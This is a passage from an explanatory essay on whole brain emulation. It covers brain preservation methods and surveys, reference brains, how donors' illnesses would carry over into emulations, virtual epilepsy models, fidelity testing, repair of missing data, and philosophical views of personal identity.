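4. They cool the body to about −130 °C. The cryoprotectant lets it solidify like glass, without ice crystals, so it can stay in storage indefinitely.

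Chemically fixing the brain first solves a problem in ordinary cryonics, which uses cryoprotectant alone. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the cryoprotectant draws water out and shrinks the brain so much that microscopists have had trouble identifying the synapses. The fixative holds the tissue in place while the cryoprotectant spreads. No known technology can undo the fixation, so the method suits scanning but not reviving the body.

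The Brain Preservation Foundation, of which Hayworth is president, offered two prizes for preserving a whole brain's connections. McIntyre's team won the first in 2016 with a rabbit brain. The foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* announced that the team had won the second in 2018 with a pig brain. Evaluators looked for damaged areas, took samples from those and other areas, and checked under an electron microscope that they could follow neurons without a break. The samples are good evidence that the wiring survives, but they do not show whether memories do. The animals were also fixed under ideal laboratory conditions.

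Human use has moved slowly. McIntyre co-founded the company Nectome, which planned in 2018 to put terminal patients on life support, anaesthetise them and pump the chemicals into them while they were still alive. Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome the 100 fatal brain freeze startup* (2018) likened this to physician-assisted suicide and reported that MIT had withdrawn from a research contract with the company. Around the same time, Nectome preserved the brain of a woman who had recently died. MarketScale's *A New Startup Promises to Preserve Your Brain Intact* reports that her brain suffered some damage because she was already dead.

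Nectome now plans to start surgery only after the patient's heart has stopped. A 2026 preprint, whose abstract the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, adapts the method for use after a physician-assisted death and tests it on pigs, chosen because their brains and circulation resemble ours. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that preservation worked well when it began within about 14 minutes of death but failed at around 18. A patient would therefore have to die at a planned time, next to the operating room, as *Nectome* also recommends.

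Pigs that die quickly are an optimistic model for people who have been ill for months. McKenzie and colleagues note that laboratory animals are often thought to be a poor model of the final stage of dying, when clots and low blood pressure can stop fixative from reaching the brain. An old patient's arteries may also be narrow or blocked.

Hoodline reported in May 2026 that Nectome would invite volunteers within months. Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*, an essay from around the same time, describes preservation as a service that Nectome "still does not provide", but also lists Nectome among about half a dozen companies that offer it. McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no method had yet preserved a whole human brain to the standard of the prizes, and nobody appears to have published such a result by October 2026.

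### What practitioners and physicians expect

Nobody can yet scan a preserved human brain and see whether the person's memories are there, so McKenzie and colleagues asked people who work in "biostasis", the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them, to estimate the odds that they are. Between April and June 2025 they invited 46 people and received answers from 22.

Each respondent was asked to imagine signing up for preservation and then dying within the next month. For each possible problem, the respondent estimated the probability that it would destroy the information needed for revival if everything else went well. The table shows the average estimates for problems with the brain or its preservation.

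| Problem | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| The method is inadequate even in ideal conditions | 38% |
| Death occurs too far from the provider | 36% |
| Staff carry out the procedure too poorly | 35% |
| Nobody notices the death soon enough | 34% |
| Brain damage before death | 27% |
| A death investigation causes too long a delay | 25% |
| The final stage of dying is too damaging | 22% |

The estimates overlap, so multiplying them would not give an overall chance of success. Respondents were estimating the risk of losing the person altogether, and they were more worried about distance, delay and poor technique than about damage before death. That doesn't mean donor illness is a lesser problem. A lasting depression, for example, might leave every memory intact, so it would hardly affect these estimates even though an emulation could inherit it.

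McKenzie and colleagues also asked how long after cardiac arrest it would become "impossible to trace at least 95% of synapses to their originating cells", assuming that cooling began within minutes. Respondents gave the time by which they thought there was a 50 per cent chance that this had happened. Most answers ranged from 3–6 hours to 2–5 days, and they were most concentrated at 12–24 hours. The wording could mean either the point at which more than 5 per cent of synapses have become untraceable or the point at which 95 per cent have, and the paper's explanation favours the second reading. A brain at that second point would be almost worthless as a source, so the answers are little help in judging how soon smaller but still serious losses begin.

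On average, respondents gave a 62 per cent probability that whole brain emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. They were asked to set aside whether preservation organisations, or humanity, would last that long, and a single well-preserved brain would be enough to count. McKenzie and colleagues, several of whom work for or own parts of preservation organisations, warn that people who choose to work in the field are likely to be optimists.

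In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed a less committed group in October 2025. The 334 US physicians, 150 in primary care and 184 in other specialties, answered through a website that verifies medical registration. The researchers described an elderly patient whose mind was intact. In this scenario, technicians preserved the patient within minutes of cardiac arrest, and tests showed that the brain's structure had survived down to its synapses and key molecules.

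The physicians then estimated the probability that "a significant amount of the neurally-encoded information" for long-term memory and personality remained, so that reviving the patient might be possible even in the distant future. Their median estimate was 25.5 per cent. The same researchers had earlier surveyed 312 neuroscientists, whose median estimate for preservation under ideal conditions was 40 per cent (described in *How likely is brain preservation to work*).

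The survey question assumed an intact mind, a quick response and a nearly perfect result, so the physicians' figure is not the chance that preservation will work for a real patient. The question also combined the survival of memories with the possibility of revival, so a physician who thought the memories would survive but that revival was impossible might have answered close to zero. Few physicians have any special knowledge of how brains store memories, so the survey is better evidence of medical opinion than of whether preservation would work.

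Doctors' views could still affect the supply of brains, because doctors control some of what happens before death. About 71 per cent of the physicians would allow a dying patient to receive heparin, a drug that prevents clots, purely to improve preservation. For patients who had chosen assisted dying, 44 per cent thought it should be legal to start preservation once the patient was unconscious but before the heart stopped, and 29 per cent disagreed. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues know of no country that allows this. If one did, patients could be preserved in conditions closer to those McIntyre's team used for the pig.

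### Whose brains have served as references

Neuroscientists and anatomists have already had to choose individual people to represent human anatomy in general. The donors for the four references below give some idea of who is available, though none of the references could serve as a source brain.

| Reference | Donor's condition | How researchers obtained the tissue | What they say about whether it is typical |
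|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic millimetre of cortex (2024) | Woman of 45 with epilepsy that drugs did not control | Surgeons removed it to reach a deeper lesion | Looked normal under a light microscope, but subtle effects of epilepsy or drugs are possible |
| BigBrain (2013) | Person of 65 with no record of neurological or psychiatric disease | Body donation after death | A detailed model of one brain, which cannot show how people vary |
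| H.M. (2014) | Man of 82 with amnesia from surgery at 27 | Planned donation after death | Studied because it was unusual |
| Visible Human (1994) | Prisoner of 39 | Body donation after execution | Chosen to represent a normal adult man |

BigBrain has the most ordinary donor of the four. Katrin Amunts and colleagues cut the brain into 7,404 slices, each 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies, and assembled the images into a three-dimensional model. The method suited a brain that had spent months in formalin, because cell bodies survive delays much better than fine axons. The model shows how densely cells are packed in each layer of the cortex but not which cells connect. Amunts's group later began work on a second brain, partly to compare people.

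Henry Molaison, known as H.M., lost the ability to form new long-term memories in 1953, when a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. After he died in 2008, Jacopo Annese and colleagues froze his brain and cut it into 2,401 slices. They found that more of his hippocampus remained than earlier accounts had suggested, and they found a small, previously unreported lesion in his left frontal lobe. Psychologists had studied him for half a century, so even a donor with an exceptionally long medical record can have damage that nobody knows about until the brain is sliced.

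The US National Library of Medicine's Visible Human Project was meant to produce images of a complete, normal man and woman. The man was Joseph Jernigan, a murderer whom Texas executed by lethal injection in 1993. Technicians froze his body and photographed it at one-millimetre intervals, which is too coarse to show cells. Execution is the clearest exception to the rule against killing healthy people, and it made available the body of a fairly young man who died at a known time. The woman was a more typical donor, who had died of heart disease at 59.

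The cubic millimetre of cortex is the closest of the four to what an emulation would need, because it shows individual synapses. Alexander Shapson-Coe, Jeff Lichtman and colleagues at Harvard and Google mapped about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it. The tissue went into fixative straight after surgery, so it avoided the long delay that follows most deaths. A few axons made dozens of synapses onto a single neuron instead of the usual one, and some formed tangled whorls that the team could not explain. The tissue came from one woman, who had epilepsy and had taken drugs for it, so the team could not tell whether the whorls came from her illness, were peculiar to her, or occur in everyone.

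## How illness in the source brain would appear in the emulation

Most early donors will probably be old or ill, so builders will need to know how copying a brain affects its illnesses. An emulation that faithfully reproduces the workings of a disordered brain will be disordered too. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, call this inevitable and then consider healthy donors. They argue that all mental functions are functions of the brain, that human brains have a propensity for mental disorder, and that an emulation would replicate all of a brain's functions. Even a healthy person's emulation would therefore have that propensity.

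The third premise is too strong, because builders would reproduce only the functions they modelled. Krzanowski and Krzanowski accept that an emulation could leave out the regulation of the body. An illness usually consists of existing damage and a process that can cause more. A scan would record the damage, such as a patch of dead cells, but the process, such as clots forming in an artery, would continue only if the builders had modelled it.

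Some philosophers hold that a person can have a mental disorder without a brain disorder, just as a program can fail on a computer with no hardware fault. Fagerberg (2022) argues in *Why Mental Disorders are not Like Software Bugs* that this reasoning is unsound. The dispute matters less for emulation than for psychiatry, because a good scan would copy what the brain has learned as well as its cells, including any "software" fault.

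### Lost tissue

A stroke cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain, and the neurons there die. The scan would show a scar or a fluid-filled hole, and the model would have no neurons there. If the stroke had destroyed areas needed for speech, the emulation would struggle to speak, as the donor did. It would also inherit any adjustments the rest of the brain had made since. It could not have another stroke unless the builders simulated blood vessels. If its synapses could change with experience, it might improve with therapy.

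Alzheimer's disease destroys synapses and neurons over many years, and the scan would copy all the losses up to the donor's death. Surviving neurons that contain tangles may work badly too, but the emulation would share that fault only if the conversion rules accounted for the tangles. A model made only of neurons and synapses would not include the spread of abnormal proteins or the death of cells, so an emulation of someone with moderate dementia would probably stay moderately demented for as long as it ran. If the donor could no longer store new memories, the emulation might believe for decades that it was still the year of the scan.

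### Unstable circuits

In an epileptic seizure, large groups of neurons fire together when they shouldn't. The cause may be a scar, badly organised cortex, or cells that fire too readily. *Mini, Lab-Grown Brains Help Understand Child Epilepsy* (Tomorrow's World Today) describes a Paris Brain Institute experiment on the third cause. Researchers grew small clusters of human brain tissue in which some cells had two mutated copies of the gene DEPDC5 and the others had one. Neurons in the clusters fired much more often than normal. Marina Maletic, the study's lead author, cautions that this extra firing is a correlate of seizures and that a cluster of cells cannot have epilepsy.

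A small trial in Beijing also suggests that the cells' excitability contributes to epilepsy. Without removing any tissue, surgeons injected three men with a virus that makes neurons in the hippocampus sensitive to low doses of the drug clozapine. According to elDiarioAR's *Inyectar un virus en el cerebro para frenar las crisis epilépticas*, average monthly seizures fell from 4.5 to 0.5 in two of the men and from four to none in the third. The trial could not separate the effect of the gene therapy from that of the drug. Still, both studies suggest that a model with the donor's exact wiring but standard neurons could fail to reproduce the donor's epilepsy.

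An emulation that did have seizures would also need to model the processes that stop them. Most seizures end by themselves within a few minutes, and neuroscientists think this is partly because acid and adenosine, a chemical that quietens neurons, build up in the tissue. Without these processes, an emulation might keep seizing until an operator paused it. Its epilepsy could also get worse even if the model included no disease process. In animals, repeated weak electrical stimulation can eventually produce seizures in a brain that had none, an effect called kindling. Something similar might happen in an emulation whose synapses strengthen with use.

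### Altered chemical signalling

In Parkinson's disease, the neurons that supply dopamine to the brain's movement circuits die. A scan would show that they were missing, but the emulation might not move as the donor did. Dopamine mostly changes how strongly other neurons respond to their inputs. A model in which synapses can only excite or inhibit, like Eon's fly, can't represent that effect, so losing the dopamine cells would change the emulation's movement too little. Even a healthy donor's emulation might move badly in such a model, since healthy movement depends on dopamine too. As with Alzheimer's, the disease would progress only if the model included the process that kills the cells.

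Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, mention a subtler effect of dopamine involving the COMT gene, which affects how the brain breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers have linked a common variant of the gene to better working memory. If builders used the same breakdown rate for every donor, they would erase that difference between donors.

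Depression has no single known chemical cause, so it is hard to say which features builders would have to copy for a donor's lasting low mood to carry over. If it did carry over, the depression could deepen or lift without any further disease process, because loneliness, repeated failures or a better life can change a mind through ordinary learning.

Addiction also depends on learning. An emulated smoker's receptors might readjust after withdrawal, but the learned associations would probably last much longer. The emulation might go years without simulated nicotine and still want a cigarette after a simulated dinner. If someone supplied more nicotine, the habit could grow stronger through the same synaptic changes that let the emulation learn anything else. Any emulation that learns from rewards could presumably become addicted, even if the donor never was.

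### Trouble that starts in the body

Infections, failing organs and some drugs can cause delirium, a sudden state of confusion. Much of it should disappear in an emulation, because the scan would not preserve the disturbed brain activity and the simulated body would have no infection. Some patients never fully recover from delirium, though, and the emulation would reproduce any lasting damage. The delirium could return only if the model responded to inflammation or toxins and its builders included them in the simulation, perhaps by mistake.

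A simulated supply of thyroid hormone would mostly correct the effects of a deficiency that began in adulthood, but perhaps not those of one that began before birth. The brain needs thyroid hormone to develop, and babies who lack it and go untreated can have a lasting intellectual disability. A scan of such a person as an adult would copy the altered brain, and normal hormone levels would not undo the changes.

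The argument about healthy donors therefore holds better for some disorders than for others. A propensity for depression or addiction would probably carry over, since both can develop through learning. A propensity for stroke would not, and one for Alzheimer's disease would only if the builders modelled the proteins involved.

### Existing models of individual patients

Researchers already model the disordered brains of particular patients, though far more coarsely than an emulation would. Wang, Triebkorn and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual brain twins*, describe a standard model that divides the brain into regions. For a network of such regions, the activity ψᵢ of region *i* changes according to

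dψᵢ/dt = L(ψᵢ) + Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ ηᵢⱼ S(ψⱼ(t − τᵢⱼ)) + w(t).

L describes how the region would behave by itself. The sum adds the signals from every other region *j*. G is the strength of the fibres between the two regions, τ is the delay along them, and η adjusts the strength for chemical changes such as a lack of dopamine. S converts a region's activity into an outgoing signal, and w is random noise. To model a disease, researchers change the terms they think it affects.

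| Condition | Suspected fault | What researchers change |
|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy | Some regions are too excitable | Excitability of each region, in L |
| Alzheimer's disease | Amyloid and tau disturb local activity | A regional setting in L, based on where the proteins are |
| Multiple sclerosis | Signals travel too slowly | Delays, τ |
| Parkinson's disease | Too little dopamine | Chemical adjustment, η |
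| Schizophrenia | Excitation and inhibition are out of balance, and chemical pathways are altered | A regional setting in L, and η |
| Healthy ageing | Fibres deteriorate | Fibre strengths, G |

The most developed of these models is the Virtual Epileptic Patient, from Viktor Jirsa and colleagues in Marseille. It is for people whose seizures begin in a limited part of the brain and do not respond to drugs. Surgery can stop the seizures, but doctors first have to work out which tissue causes them. The method has five steps:

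1. Software divides an MRI scan of the patient's brain into 162 regions and uses a second type of MRI to estimate the fibres between them.
2. Each region receives a copy of the Epileptor, a set of equations that can start, spread and end a seizure.
3. Doctors record the patient's seizures through electrodes inside the brain.
4. A statistical algorithm starts from the assumption that every region is healthy, then searches for the levels of excitability that best explain the recordings. Regions above a threshold count as the likely source of the seizures.
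5. Researchers can remove regions from the model to predict what surgery would do.

In *Delineating epileptogenic networks using brain imaging data and personalized modeling*, Wang, Woodman and colleagues tested the method on the records of 53 patients. About 60 per cent of the regions it identified were also on the clinicians' list (a precision of 0.6). Surgeons had operated on 25 of the patients. On average, they had left in place 2.8 per cent of the regions the model identified in patients who became free of seizures, and 40.7 per cent in those who still had seizures. Physics World's *virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* explains that the model may have found faulty tissue in the second group that the surgeons missed.

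That reading is plausible, but the study looked back at patients whose treatment was over. People with widespread epilepsy might have more regions above the threshold and also do worse after surgery. This could produce the same pattern even if the model gave surgeons no useful new information.

A trial called EPINOV is testing whether the method helps. La Tribune's *Epinov et son cerveau virtuel à l'heure des essais cliniques* (2020) reports that it began in July 2019 and that the organisers expected to include more than 300 patients within three years. Veeva's *improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software vep*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 356 participants randomly assigned to two groups. The surgical plan takes account of the model in only one group, and everyone involved knows which group a patient is in.

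The trial has taken much longer than planned. *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, EBRAINS's summary of a conference session in December 2025, says the evaluation phase should end by late 2026, with analysis to follow. The session included a patient for whom the model suggested that a smaller operation could have stopped the seizures, but nobody can check this because the patient had already had the larger one. Jirsa, who chaired the session, is also EBRAINS's chief science officer. No outcome results appear to have been published by October 2026, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, still class the method as largely investigational. They add that greater confidence about where seizures start does not automatically mean that more patients become seizure-free.

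These models are far from emulation. *Virtual brain twins for stimulation in epilepsy* (Wang, Dollomaja and colleagues, 2025) presents a finer version with 20,284 points on the surface of the cortex, each covering about 10 square millimetres. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so each point represents nearly 800,000 of them. Its designers aim for a twin that is "as simple as possible, but as complex as necessary" for a medical question, rather than one that copies as much detail as possible.

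Jirsa's group assumes in advance that epilepsy takes the form of raised excitability, then searches for where it is raised. In an emulation, the donor's seizures would have to arise from the scanned cells and connections, without anyone programming them in. That would be a much more demanding test of the builders' rules for converting the scan into a model.

### Three explanations for the same fault

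An emulation might fail a memory test because the donor's memory was failing, because technicians preserved the hippocampus badly, or because the model's rules for changing synapses are wrong. Its behaviour could be identical in all three cases. Krzanowski and Krzanowski expect flaws in construction to cause mental disorders in emulations, in addition to any carried over from the source brain. Linssen and Koene add that low-fidelity emulations might develop disorders that do not exist in nature.

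A connection lost to illness or decay after death can look the same as one the tracing software missed. Linssen and Koene point out that human checkers have found such omissions in the connectome of a fruit fly larva, and that in a person, similar omissions could erase memories and look like amnesia.

Some faults are easier to trace. A computer calculates a model's activity in small steps of time, and if the steps are too long, neurons can fire in unison when they should not. An operator might mistake this for the donor's epilepsy. Linssen and Koene note that the synchrony gradually disappears as the steps get shorter, so the operator could halve them and run the emulation again, which would take about twice as much computation. If the seizures stopped, the software would probably be the cause.

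The location of a fault can also help identify its cause. Damage from poor preservation tends to follow blocked blood vessels or get worse with depth, while a wrong conversion rule affects every synapse of the same type, wherever it is. But damage from illness can also follow blood vessels, because narrowed arteries cause strokes during life and obstruct the fixative after death. To distinguish illness from poor preservation in those cases, builders would need to know what the donor was like before the scan.

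In this invented example, an emulation cannot form new memories, and the fault is assumed to have a single cause. Before looking at the donor's records, the builders estimate a 60 per cent chance of model error, 30 per cent of processing damage and 10 per cent of donor illness. They then find that the donor had failed memory tests before the scan. The tests would have detected a real deficit 90 per cent of the time, and a healthy donor would have had only a 5 per cent chance of failing them, perhaps through tiredness or nerves.

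By Bayes' rule, the builders multiply each starting probability by the probability of the test result, then divide by the total.

| Cause | Starting probability | Probability of the failed tests | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 22% |
| Processing damage | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 11% |
| Donor illness | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 67% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.135 | 100% |

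Because the donor failed the tests, donor illness goes from the least likely explanation to the most likely. Its probability would have fallen to about 1 per cent if the donor had passed. Either way, model error remains twice as likely as processing damage, because the donor's records don't cover what happened after death. The builders could distinguish between those two by running the same software on a better-preserved brain.

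All three faults could easily occur together. A patient with early Alzheimer's disease might die slowly, lose more tissue before fixation, and then be emulated with a model that has poor rules for learning. Finding evidence of the illness would not rule out a software fault, and correcting one fault might leave the emulation just as forgetful.

### Testing an emulation against its donor

Linssen and Koene propose a set of tests that would make such comparisons routine. Both belong to the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on emulation, and in their paper they assume that emulation will succeed. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match those of the person it came from, and they would measure it at two levels.

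Testers would measure how often the emulation's neurons fire, how the gaps between their signals vary, how strongly their activity is correlated, and how the network responds to a stimulus. They would also assess the emulation's behaviour with standard psychological tests. In an N-back test, for instance, a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever one matches the letter *N* places earlier. Other tests cover planning, language, movement and social understanding. Linssen and Koene would add personal questions about the donor's memories and tests of the donor's professional skills.

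An emulation should match the donor's test scores, even low ones. If the donor has dyslexia, the emulation should too. If a donor recalled 8 words from a list of 30 and the emulation recalled 25, the builders would have to look for an error in the copy, even though a clinician might welcome the improvement.

The comparison depends on when the donor and the emulation are tested. Linssen and Koene expect that losing a biological body could change someone's personality and goals, so they suggest testing the emulation right after the upload, before it adapts. A dying donor also changes. If the donor last took the tests a year before death, a lower score from the emulation could reflect that last year of illness. Builders would want to test the donor as close to death as the donor could manage, and also earlier, to measure how fast the donor was declining.

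Researchers have not agreed on which tests an emulation should take or how closely its results should match the donor's. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) argues that the answer depends on what the emulation is for, and that medical uses would require evidence that both the person's abilities and their sense of self had survived. Linssen and Koene accept that even a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient. Illness makes the problem worse, because an emulation method that ruined every donor's memory would still get an excellent fidelity score on a memory test if the donor had amnesia.

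### The missing healthy comparison

Suppose builders have tried their method only on people with failing memories, and every emulation has a failing memory. The method might be copying accurately, or it might be destroying memory in everyone it copies, and these results give no reason to prefer either explanation. Emulating one healthy person could settle the question, because an emulation that formed memories normally would show that the method does not destroy memory in everyone.

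The lack of a healthy case also makes the starting odds in the invented example less reliable. Builders who had never seen their software work on a healthy person would have to guess how often it fails. If they had started with 85 per cent for model error, 12 per cent for processing damage and 3 per cent for donor illness, the same failed tests would have raised the probability of donor illness to only about 36 per cent.

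Epilepsy researchers have a related problem, because no test shows for certain which tissue causes a patient's seizures. *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort* (Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with 30 simulated patients, created from the data of 30 real ones. Researchers can choose where the fault is in a simulated patient and check whether a method finds it. This tests the method only on the kinds of fault the simulation can produce, and real brains may go wrong in other ways.

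Builders could test their method on healthy animals with known abilities. For example, they could train a group of mice, induce epilepsy in half of them, and emulate them all. A good method should produce seizures only in the emulations of the epileptic mice, and all the emulations should remember as much of the training as the originals did. Success would show that the method does not create seizures or destroy memories, at least in mice. It would provide little evidence about language or the effects of a long human death, and Maletic notes that human cortex develops in ways that mouse cortex does not.

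Records made during the donor's life would help builders recognise the donor's illness in the emulation. People who had electrodes implanted before epilepsy surgery would be unusually good donors, because builders could compare the emulation's seizures with recordings of the donor's own. School results, letters and videos could also show what the donor was able to do before becoming ill. But records cover only what somebody thought to measure or keep, and builders would still have only the ill brain to scan.

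Several donors with different illnesses could partly stand in for one healthy donor. If an emulation of someone with Parkinson's disease formed new memories and an emulation of someone with amnesia moved normally, the method would have passed a test of both memory and movement. Builders could test other abilities the same way, one donor at a time. This approach would not work for a fault that all the donors shared. If every donor had died slowly in old age and every emulation was strangely apathetic, the apathy might come from age, from dying or from the software, and more donors of the same kind would not reveal which.

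## Repairing an emulation, and whether it is still the donor

Builders who have found the likely cause of a fault can try to remove it. They might change a general setting, such as how readily neurons fire. They might rebuild missing structure by inferring it from the surrounding tissue or from other people's brains. They might also try to restore memories whose physical record is gone. Since an operator can edit any value in a software model, the hard part is knowing which value is correct.

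### Changing a general setting

A general setting applies to a whole class of neurons or synapses. Linssen and Koene point out that an operator could replace every neuron of one type with a variant from a library, even one brain region at a time. Builders might make some neurons less excitable in an emulation that has seizures, or raise the simulated dopamine in one that moves like a Parkinson's patient. They could do this without knowing what any particular synapse stores, but they would need to know which setting is wrong, what its value should be, and what else depends on it.

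Adjusting the setting until the emulation works is the obvious method, but it can mislead, as Liu (2026) shows in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*. Liu used a real fly's wiring to model the mushroom body, the part of the brain that learns which smells predict reward or punishment, and tried 200 combinations of values for seven parameters that the wiring does not determine. In the combinations that let the model learn, one subtype of neuron tended to make up a small share of the active cells. Published imaging suggests that the real share is about 44 per cent, and the model failed to learn at that value.

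Anyone who had tuned this model by its performance would have ended up with a working circuit, but with settings that real flies probably don't have and a fault still hidden in the model. Builders of a human emulation could likewise think they had cured the donor's memory disorder when they had only changed a healthy setting to compensate for a fault in their own conversion rules.

Good performance does not show that the mechanism is right either. Liu cites a group of fly vision models that fell into two clusters with almost equal average errors on their task (5.297 and 5.316), even though one type of motion-detecting neuron preferred opposite directions in the two clusters.

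A single change can also affect similar neurons differently. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), a paper on circuits that produce rhythms, explains that neurons with very different internal parameters can behave alike in isolation, but shifting the same parameter in all of them produces responses that vary widely and are hard to predict. Builders would therefore do better to change a setting in small steps and check the emulation's activity after each one.

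Some differences between a repaired emulation and its donor might not appear until the emulation learned something. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes two small artificial networks with different connections but identical outputs, even with noise added to their inputs. Their outputs diverged once both began training on a new task. A repaired emulation might match the donor on every test at first, then learn in a way the donor would not have.

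### Rebuilding missing structure

In their discussion of data interpolation, Sandberg and Bostrom propose replacing lost or corrupted scan data with probabilistic guesses, then using later stages of the reconstruction to check which guess makes the most sense. For example, if joining two fragments would give one neuron two cell bodies, the join is probably wrong.

Narrow gaps are the easiest to fill. One cutting method damages a strip of tissue up to 5 micrometres wide between neighbouring columns, and Sandberg and Bostrom think these damaged edges may be the main source of lost data. An axon that enters the strip on one side should come out on the other, so software has to match the ends. They expect the matching to work if the strip is narrow compared with the distance over which the image stays similar. A wrong match could connect a long axon to the wrong part of the brain.

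A large gap leaves too few ends to match. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest filling it with generic neurons and connections, generated from models informed by statistics from well-scanned tissue. The aim would be to leave the function of the whole network unchanged. Builders would need to know what is typical of the missing region and how it normally connects to its neighbours.

Repeating patterns in the brain would improve guesses about how to fill gaps in the emulation. But Sandberg and Bostrom warn that departures from those patterns may be especially important in emulating a particular person, because they can reflect individual characteristics. A repair that filled every gap with typical tissue would leave those characteristics out.

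Before guessing at missing information, builders should check whether it is gone. Some synapses are "silent", meaning that they lack the receptors they need to respond normally. They look the same as active synapses under an electron microscope, so a scan without molecular labels would miss the difference even if the tissue had preserved it. Some scanning methods could leave slices that technicians can re-examine, which would give better evidence about the donor than data from any number of other brains.

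### What guessing can recover

To restore a lost memory, builders would need the particular pattern that the donor's experience left in the brain. In McKenzie and colleagues' survey of brain preservation specialists, 17 of the 21 who chose a standard answer agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths.

Suppose that each lost synapse was either strong or weak, and that population data allow builders to guess which with 90 per cent accuracy, independently for each synapse. The uncertainty that remains is

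*H* = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits per synapse,

where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a memory depended on 100 such synapses, about 47 bits would be unknown, which is like having to choose among 130 trillion equally likely patterns. The builders would get about 90 of the 100 synapses right on average. Their chance of getting them all right would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent. Even with 99 per cent accuracy, it would be only 37 per cent.

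A faster computer would not help, because the builders lack evidence about this donor. They could also reach the 90 per cent accuracy without recovering anything particular to the donor. If nine in ten synapses of this type are weak in everybody, making all of them weak would be enough. Every donor would then receive the same repair, and it would wrongly make weak every synapse that experience had strengthened.

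Letters, photographs and relatives could supply some facts about the donor's life. Builders could teach the emulation that the donor spent a summer in Porto, and it would know this the way people know family stories about their own infancy. Builders might eventually learn to create something that felt like a memory, but they would have to invent whatever the records left out, such as the smell of the kitchen.

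### Why a guessed brain might still work

An emulation with 10% of its synapses wrong might still work well, because many different arrangements of synapses can do the same job. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses. The neurons' preference for lines at a particular angle did not change significantly. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025), model neurons based on recordings from the hippocampus kept nearly the same output after losing the vast majority of their inputs. Those inputs are statistical links inferred from activity, so this is weaker evidence about losing real synapses.

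Small errors can matter too. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions.

Redundancy also weakens the assumption that each lost synapse requires a separate guess. Suppose the brain stores each of the 100 strong-or-weak values in three synapses instead of one, and damage destroys a third of all synapses at random. All three copies of a value are lost only one time in 27, so the builders have to guess about four values and can read the rest from surviving copies. If each guess is 90 per cent likely to be right, their chance of recovering all 100 values is about 69 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent if each value had only one copy.

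Real damage is rarely random. If all three copies depended on one blood vessel and it became blocked, they would probably disappear together. The builders' errors could also be linked. If all 100 synapses depended on whether the donor had learned to read music, one guess would settle them all, with a 90 per cent chance of being right. So 0.003 per cent is not an estimate for a real memory. McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody knows what share of its synapses a brain can lose before memories disappear, and that the answer probably depends on the type of memory.

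Good performance by a repaired emulation would not show that the donor's memories were back. A rebuilt hippocampus might form new memories perfectly without restoring old ones. The emulation might describe childhood holidays by the sea only because most people of the donor's age and town had them. Its sincerity would not show that the memories were real, since people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often linked to heavy drinking, sometimes fill gaps with false memories that they fully believe.

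A fair test would use facts the builders had kept out of the repair. They could set aside half of the donor's diary and ask the emulation about events described only in that half. If it did much better than someone with a similar background would by guessing, some of the donor's memories must have survived.

### Three views of identity

In everyday speech, "the same person" has two meanings. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, illustrates them with two white billiard balls, which are qualitatively identical because they are exactly alike, but not numerically identical because they are two separate balls. Painting one red changes its qualities, but it is still the same ball. Any repair changes an emulation's qualities, so the harder question is whether the repaired emulation is numerically the same person as the donor.

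On bodily and biological views of personal identity, no emulation is the donor, however accurate it is and whether or not it has been repaired. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a Physical Criterion under which a person continues to exist only if enough of their brain continues to exist as the brain of a living person. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, argues that each of us is an animal. When someone sits thinking in a chair, a human animal is also sitting there and thinking, so the person is the animal unless there are two thinkers in the chair. Scanning destroys the brain and the animal dies, so the donor does not survive on either view.

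On psychological continuity views, a person persists through overlapping chains of memories, intentions, desires and character traits. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit counts the links as strong if, over any day, there are at least half as many as in nearly everyone's ordinary life. Proponents disagree about what must cause the links. The strictest version requires the normal cause, a continuing brain, and so excludes emulations. A looser version accepts any reliable cause, which could include an accurate scan. The loosest accepts any cause, so even a builder's lucky guess about a lost memory would count.

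Copying is a problem for all these versions, because two emulations of one donor would be two different people, so they could not both be the donor. Parfit imagines a machine that scans him and builds a replica on Mars but leaves him on Earth with a few days to live. The replica is plainly someone else, but it has all his intentions and will finish his book. Parfit argues that being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival", whether or not the replica is him.

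Parfit's spectrum cases support this conclusion. In the Combined Spectrum, surgeons replace some proportion of his cells, and the more they replace, the less the resulting person resembles him. The cases range from replacing nothing to destroying his body and building a replica of Greta Garbo. If the question "Is it me?" always had a yes-or-no answer, then at some point replacing a few more cells would turn Parfit into somebody else. He finds this hard to believe, and notes that no experiment could locate the point.

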